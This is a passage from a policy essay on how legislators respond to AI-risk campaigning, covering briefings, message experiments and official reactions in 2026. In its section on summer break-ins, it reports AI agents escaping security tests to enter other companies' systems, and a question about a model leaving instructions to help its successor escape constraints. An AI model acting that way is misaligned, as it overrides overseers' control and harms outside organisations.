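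A longer discussion can also change minds, at least briefly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience before and after a short talk arguing that superhuman AI threatens extinction, which was followed by a conversation that raised counterarguments. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs. There was no control group, and the speaker co-wrote the paper. Still, the greater response among people who had heard little about the subject resembles the result of the email experiment, where legislators in states with no AI laws were the most interested.

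### What an experiment on funding a study could look like

None of these experiments measured support for funding an official study of AI risk. The closest is *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, which reports a large trial of incentives meant to get more families to use college savings accounts. The incentives did not work. A later survey found that state officials who run savings programs had expected much better results. Officials who saw the findings became less optimistic about the incentives and less interested in running further experiments.

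This is some of the best evidence that unwelcome findings can reduce demand for research, as Rayner's idea of uncomfortable knowledge would suggest. The officials accepted the bad news and then wanted less research, though they may have had a more innocent reason, such as deciding that experiments were a poor use of money. If officials react to AI studies in the same way, one alarming report could make the next one harder to commission.

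A direct test could build on the method Schiff and Schiff used. A nonpartisan organization that legislators already trust would write to all of the roughly 7,300 state legislative offices, offering the text of a bill to spend $2 million studying how advanced AI could affect the state's public safety and economy. State legislators often introduce bills that only order a study or set up a task force, so the request would be ordinary. The organizers would randomly divide the offices into three groups of about 2,400. Every office would be offered the same bill, but the first group's letter would describe it neutrally, the second's would emphasize catastrophe, and the third's would emphasize jobs.

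The letters could also test whether officials avoid studies because they fear having to act on the findings. Half of each group would learn that the bill includes a response plan and money to carry it out. If this fear holds legislators back, that half should be more interested than the other, even though the bill would cost more. If the price is the main obstacle, that half should be less interested.

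The organizers would then record whether anyone in each office asked for the text, whether the legislator sponsored the bill, how the legislator voted, and whether the state provided the money. They could also survey the legislators about their beliefs and their support for the study. The questions should require a trade-off, for instance by asking legislators to choose between the AI study and a flood study at the same price. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) used a related method, in which 1,713 local policymakers weighed different kinds of evidence when deciding whether to recommend expanding a policy.

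The most important steps are the hardest to measure because few legislators take them. The invented figures below illustrate how many offices each group would need for an 80 percent chance of detecting a modest effect.

| Outcome | With the neutral letter | With a more persuasive letter | Offices needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the study in a survey | 40% | 45% | About 1,500 |
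| Asks for the text of the bill | 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |
| Sponsors the bill | 1% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |

The trial could detect a change in requests for the text and, if enough legislators answered the survey, a change in opinions. It could not reliably detect a 50 percent rise in sponsorship, because each group would need more offices than the country has. Effects would be even harder to detect in Congress, where an experiment that split the 535 members into two groups would probably miss an increase from 20 to 25 percent in any outcome.

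Legislators also talk to each other. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research showing that when a legislator joins a new committee in the middle of a term, colleagues who usually cosponsor bills with that legislator start voting with them more often on the committee's subjects. A persuasive letter to one office could therefore influence another office that received the neutral version, making the difference between the letters' effects look smaller than it is. The organizers could avoid this by sending every office in a state the same letter, but they would then have only 50 states to compare. Repeating the trial over several legislative sessions would help, as long as the bill and the letters stayed the same.

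## What briefings and AI incidents have done to lawmakers' views

Campaigners have briefed hundreds of lawmakers on AI risk since 2023. In 2026 officials had to respond to an AI model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and then a series of break-ins by AI agents. Neither the briefings nor the events had a control group, so they are weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment. But they involved decisions that the experiments did not measure, such as whether to sign a public statement or open an inquiry.

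### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, which published the letter supporting Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, started with no contacts in Parliament. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes more than 150 meetings that García Martínez held for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. Of these, 140 were introductory briefings, 126 attended by lawmakers and 14 only by their staff. MPs made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

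ControlAI asked the lawmakers to sign a short statement. It notes that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises specialized AI for science and medicine but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It also calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the government had promised. Over 100 lawmakers had signed by February 2026.

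The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues to point to and felt they were taking a bigger risk. The total then grew steadily from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50 as ControlAI gave more briefings. After that, each new signature took less effort. Supporters introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and more constituents used ControlAI's online tool to write to their MPs.

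García Martínez learned to make a concrete request early in the meeting after one lawmaker interrupted her to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She also recommends persistence. In an earlier account, *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), she writes that she followed up relentlessly with people who had not replied, and that some of them thanked her. A busy MP may answer only the message at the top of the inbox. At the end of each meeting, she tried to ask which colleague might also be interested.

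García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers were only somewhat familiar with AI, and one staff member told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". She found that a lawmaker's party mattered less than personal background, such as training in computer science or earlier work on environmental problems.

Constituents' emails seem to have won few signatures directly. In a 2026 evaluation of the campaign, lgonza, who belongs to the campaign group Torchbearer Community, and a coauthor reported that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which led directly to an estimated 5 to 10 signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails. The emails may also have made some MPs more willing to accept a meeting, which this estimate would miss.

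### What the signatures measure

By May 5, 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatures, 93 from the Westminster Parliament and 32 from the other legislatures. According to the evaluation, about 48.5 percent of lawmakers who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate excludes anyone who signed without a meeting. If it applies to all of the campaign's roughly 160 meetings, about 78 signatures came from briefings and about 47 came in other ways.

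In May 2025, after the first 70 or so briefings, García Martínez had put the rate at one in three. If both figures count signatures in the same way, roughly 60 percent of the lawmakers briefed later must have signed. ControlAI may have improved its pitch, or seeing colleagues sign may have reassured lawmakers. But supporters may also have introduced ControlAI to colleagues who were already inclined to agree. Lawmakers choose whether to accept a briefing, so none of these rates shows how a typical lawmaker would respond.

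The evaluators compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They thought the closest match was Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI gained supporters faster, at about 70 a year counting only Westminster, with around three people working on Parliament and a much less familiar subject. The evaluators disclose a conflict of interest because ControlAI staff helped found Torchbearer Community and ControlAI commented on a draft.

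Their comparison also shows how much further a campaign can go than ControlAI's, which has not yet changed a law. Friends of the Earth, which had well over 100 staff, launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005. It got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and persuaded 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion. The Climate Change Act became law three and a half years after the launch.

Lawmakers who sign the statement call for regulation, not for a study, and signing costs no public money. The campaign has come closest to requesting an official study with Sobel's "kill-switch" amendment of March 2026, which he drafted with ControlAI's input. It would also have required a minister to report on the causes of AI emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment, while around 46 had signed the statement by May. More than 70 MPs and peers later backed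 the proposed ban, so many supporters will go beyond the original statement. Nobody has asked them whether they would take money from another program to pay for a study.

The campaign has also mostly reached backbenchers, who, unlike ministers, cannot order a study. The evaluators found records of at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can still press ministers with questions and amendments, as they did in the Lords in January 2026.

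### Briefings in other countries

ControlAI has since taken its method abroad. Andrea (2026), writing for the group, reports that by March it had briefed 279 lawmakers, as well as more than 90 US congressional offices. Andrea also credits its work in Canada, where it had only one staff member, with leading to a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Hearings are closer to an official inquiry than signatures are, but the claim that ControlAI's work led to them comes from ControlAI itself.

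An earlier effort in Washington produced more interest than action. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus, then at the Center for AI Safety, held with congressional staff in May and June 2023. The staff were glad to have someone answer basic questions, and were more open to discussing extinction than Orpheus had expected. Many seemed worried but had no plans to act, and were pleased that someone else was working on the problem.

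In about a tenth of the offices, staff said their member was very interested and was considering introducing a bill or helping to lead someone else's. Orpheus counted about four staff members who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help. Many people asked to see draft legislation, which Orpheus had not brought.

The head of the French think tank CeSIA gave a gloomier account in 2026. It is one advocate's impression after two years of meetings with European and international officials. The head estimated that at least a third of the policymakers at the international forums did not know that serious people saw a big problem, and concluded that a single conversation achieves almost nothing. Officials, in this view, need to hear the same message from several independent people.

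None of these campaigners measured what officials believed before and after a meeting. García Martínez and Orpheus both caution that people in politics are polite to visitors. The campaigners relied instead on signs such as whether an official offered an introduction, sent further questions or agreed to take a public position.

### Whether to mention extinction in the first meeting

Campaigners disagree about whether to name the worst outcome at once or start with harms that officials already worry about. The best evidence for naming it at once comes from ControlAI. MPs and their staff, when first shown the group's statement, predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 lawmakers signed it. ControlAI did not try a milder statement on a comparable group, however, so it cannot tell whether one would have attracted more signatures or fewer.

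The statement is also easier to sign than it looks. Its opening sentence reports the documented fact that eminent people have warned of extinction, so a lawmaker can sign without predicting anything. García Martínez does something similar in person. She hands over the list of scientists and company heads who signed the 2023 warning, and the lawmaker starts reading the names and wants to know what worried them. If she simply said that AI could cause extinction, she would have to prove it.

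CeSIA's head argues that vague language stops the message from reaching officials. About ten groups, most of which had publicly called for limits on AI, prepared a joint submission to an international consultation. They named no specific risk because they feared that officials who disagreed would stop reading. CeSIA urged them to name the risks and eventually declined to sign. Orpheus similarly regrets that loss of control was usually one item in a longer list of dangers at the 2023 meetings, and would now emphasize it more.

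Some evidence, however, favors starting with nearer harms. In September 2026 the senior Democrat on a House committee told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. Extinction also ranked below jobs and children in the message tests, although those involved voters, not officials. Even CeSIA's head accepts that a first meeting can sometimes leave out the full argument, if the proposal makes sense without it.

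The same senior Democrat supported a select committee on AI, a temporary specialist panel. The lawmaker thought it would be "a waste" for the office's own staff to learn so much about AI when the panel could "do that work for me". This favors asking for studies, because a legislator who rejects the forecast of extinction may still want someone else to look into it, while a ban on superintelligence requires much more agreement about the danger. Campaigners who start with nearer harms still need to get loss of control into the text of the study, or the researchers may never examine it.

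### Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026

*What Washington Says About AGI* reported that few members of Congress were talking about very advanced AI at the start of 2026. Then in April, what Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do to computer security alarmed officials who did not work on AI policy.

On April 7 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television. The next week, policymakers discussed the model at the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Bloomberg's *Mythos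 AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) describes their dread but says war in the Middle East dominated the talks.

On June 2, President Trump signed his order on testing advanced models. Two days later, House members published a draft bill that would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described "a familiar pattern" in which an AI company produces a frighteningly powerful model, officials scramble, states advance laws, and Congress then tries to write a national standard.

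Around June 10, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for four dangers, including loss of control. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for companies and agencies after deciding it had "appropriate safeguards" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). The department could act within days because it already had the power to impose export controls. Mandatory tests for loss of control would have required new rules, and the administration has kept its testing program voluntary.

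Legislators also saw the technology for themselves. After a private demonstration in June, Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said, "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary", according to The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). A demonstration may be more convincing than a briefing about future dangers, but here the product's maker chose what the audience saw.

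Nearly all of these responses were about hacking. CeSIA's head noticed the same focus in meetings with ministers' advisers, who took cyber risks more seriously after Mythos but did not become more concerned about other AI risks. This counts against the hope that concern about a nearer harm will lead to concern about loss of control without further persuasion.

The official testing that followed was also hard for outsiders to examine. In August the White House gave a handful of technology companies an outline of its voluntary process for reviewing models but did not publish the details. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued.

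### The break-ins of summer 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from security tests and entered other companies' systems. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the first large response from Congress, a set of August 10 letters organized by Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat.

*Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one question to OpenAI was whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Casar's office describes the other letters in *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) and *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). The table lists the letters and the main official responses over the next two months.

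| Date | Kind of response | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Questions | 29 House members sent OpenAI 23 questions |
| August 10 | Questions | 22 House members asked Anthropic about three break-ins |
| August 10 | Request for hearings | 19 House members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to call in the heads of AI companies |
| September 4 | Questions | The chair of the Commons technology committee asked what assessment the UK government had made |
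| Early September | Inquiry | Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions for a planned subcommittee investigation |
| Mid-September | Briefing | Senator Bernie Sanders planned a closed session for both parties with Geoffrey Hinton and other experts |
| Mid-September | Request for a vote | Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed for their bill on testing AI models |
| October | Assessment | The Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including the control of models |

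Most of the early responses were requests that the recipients could refuse. According to Rep. Greg Casar's office (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both answered him, but neither was as open as he had asked, and on September 2 he complained that OpenAI had not released its logs. Only Speaker Johnson could schedule the hearings Casar wanted, and Johnson showed no interest in acting on AI before the election. The October report is the only item in the table that is clearly an official study, and it came from the executive branch, which did not need a vote.

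The response in Congress grew much larger in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he had been a researcher for four months. Coxon wrote on September 8 that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members, including a handful of Republicans, then called for urgent action. LaCasse reports that senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill, and that sources close to the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive. If the sources were right, one person's warning may have moved these senators more than several break-ins did. But the break-ins had made the warning easier to believe, and Congress is usually away in August, so some of the September reaction may have been a delayed response to the events of July.

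### Why some officials saw hype

Anthropic gains from a reputation for building the most powerful models and for being the company most worried about them. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported a specialist's view that Anthropic's warnings about its own AI were "pure hype", made while it was presenting itself as more responsible than its rivals. Ministers' advisers asked CeSIA's head whether the warnings about Mythos were hype too. The suspicion is reasonable, because officials often cannot test a model themselves and must rely on the seller's description. The Commerce Department also changed course within two weeks, which may have made the danger look smaller than the original order implied.

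García Martínez sometimes hears this objection from British lawmakers. She replies that the warnings also come from scientists such as Hinton, who left Google to speak freely, and from employees who gave up valuable shares to speak out. Coxon also gave up his equity in Anthropic. This helps show that the warnings are sincere, but they could still be mistaken. The senior Democrat who spoke to Solender said only "I think he's wrong" about Coxon, and did not accuse him of marketing.

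The July break-ins were harder to dismiss as advertising, because they embarrassed the companies and affected outsiders. But officials could still conclude only that the companies had been careless. Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless", and Casar raised the possibility of negligence in his letter to Anthropic. An official who sees only negligence will investigate the company, while one who thinks any developer could lose control of such a system has more reason to order a general assessment.

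### What makes a warning shot persuasive

A warning shot is a limited AI incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger. Some campaigners expect one to persuade people for them. Elmore argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that most incidents will confuse people instead. She imagines an AI system that kills thousands of intensive care patients. Hospitals first blame a power cut or a faulty software update, lawyers offer other explanations, and by the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest.

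Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, proposes three conditions for a warning shot to work:

- The incident supplies information that people already think would show that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action.
- People can quickly recognize what it means.
- It points to an appropriate next step.

Mythos met these conditions fairly well as a warning about hacking. Bankers and finance ministers already knew what a serious cyberattack could do, they could understand the threat quickly, and the next step was to strengthen their defenses. Mythos did less well as a warning about loss of control, which many of them had never considered. The July incidents were more relevant to that danger, and the companies themselves identified AI as the cause. But legislators did not agree on what to do next. Within days of Coxon's post, members had proposed a compulsory "kill switch", a special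 session of Congress, a select committee and a ban on superintelligence.

Elmore bases her conditions largely on her own reaction to ChatGPT and a few disappointing cases, so they are plausible but untested. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* adds further conditions, including that an incident must turn people against AI development. It predicts that cyberattacks will mostly lead to more use of AI in defense, which fits the reaction to Mythos. That outcome would be a failure for someone who wants to halt AI development, which is the post's aim. It matters less for an official study, because a legislator who wants more AI in cybersecurity also has a reason to find out whether it will stay under control.

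Some people may barely change their minds even after a disaster. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which skeptics would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10 to 0.25 percent if a series of AI incidents had killed 100,000 people or done more than $10 billion in damage. But people are not always good at predicting their own reactions, and a real disaster might affect them more than an imagined one.

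### Why prepared proposals matter

The political scientist John Kingdon explained in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why governments act on a problem at one time and ignore it at another. He described three mostly separate streams: problems that have officials' attention, worked-out proposals, and political conditions such as elections and the public mood. A policy window opens when an event or political change gives advocates a chance to join the three. It usually closes soon, so a proposal that experts begin to write after the event may arrive too late.

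The Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 shows how fast a government can spend money when an event creates a political opportunity. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* recounts that Congress passed a major education law in less than a year, and that by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget was triple its pre-launch level. Many Americans already knew about Soviet science, but the satellite made them see it as a threat. Supporters of federal aid to education had been trying to pass bills for years, so they had proposals ready.

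Hawley and Blumenthal were in a similar position in September 2026. They had introduced their bill to test AI models a year earlier, so they could ask for a vote on a finished text. In a letter that Solender obtained, they wrote that the break-ins had "removed lingering doubts" about what AI agents could do to computer systems. They had a problem and a proposal, but political conditions were poor because the House was due to meet for only four more days before the election and its leaders did not want to regulate AI.

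A request for a study is easier to prepare than a law on AI development because it can fit into a few paragraphs of a larger bill. Before the next incident, campaigners could draft the text, choose an agency to do the work, propose a budget and find a sponsor in each party. Orpheus found that staff took visitors more seriously if they brought draft legislation. Preparation would also help with Elmore's third condition, because officials alarmed by an incident would already have a next step.

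### What the timing cannot prove

Far more members of Congress seemed to take the danger seriously in November than in January, but the briefings, Mythos and the break-ins were not the only possible causes. Coxon resigned in the same period, there was an election campaign, and lobbying was constant. OpenAI itself was urging Congress to pass safety requirements that September. Any of these, or all of them together, could have changed lawmakers' views.

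The effect of ControlAI's campaign is similarly hard to isolate. García Martínez acknowledges that sexualized deepfakes and the visible progress of AI were also making British lawmakers more interested. Some apparent responses began before the event that seemed to cause them. Congress created the Pentagon's AI Futures committee four months before Mythos alarmed the banks, and the House draft of June 2026 ran to 269 pages, so work on much of it had probably begun before the alarm too.

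An official's stated reason for acting is better evidence of what influenced them than the timing. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the break-ins, but they already wanted their bill and would have looked for any event that helped it. It would be stronger evidence if a member who had opposed such a bill switched sides and gave the break-ins as the reason.

Briefings are easier to test than incidents, because campaigners choose whom to invite and when. Since ControlAI cannot meet every lawmaker in a new country at once, it could invite a randomly chosen half this year and the rest next year, and compare what the two groups say and sponsor before the second group is invited. The comparison should include everyone in the first group, whether or not they accepted, because lawmakers who were already interested would be more likely to accept.
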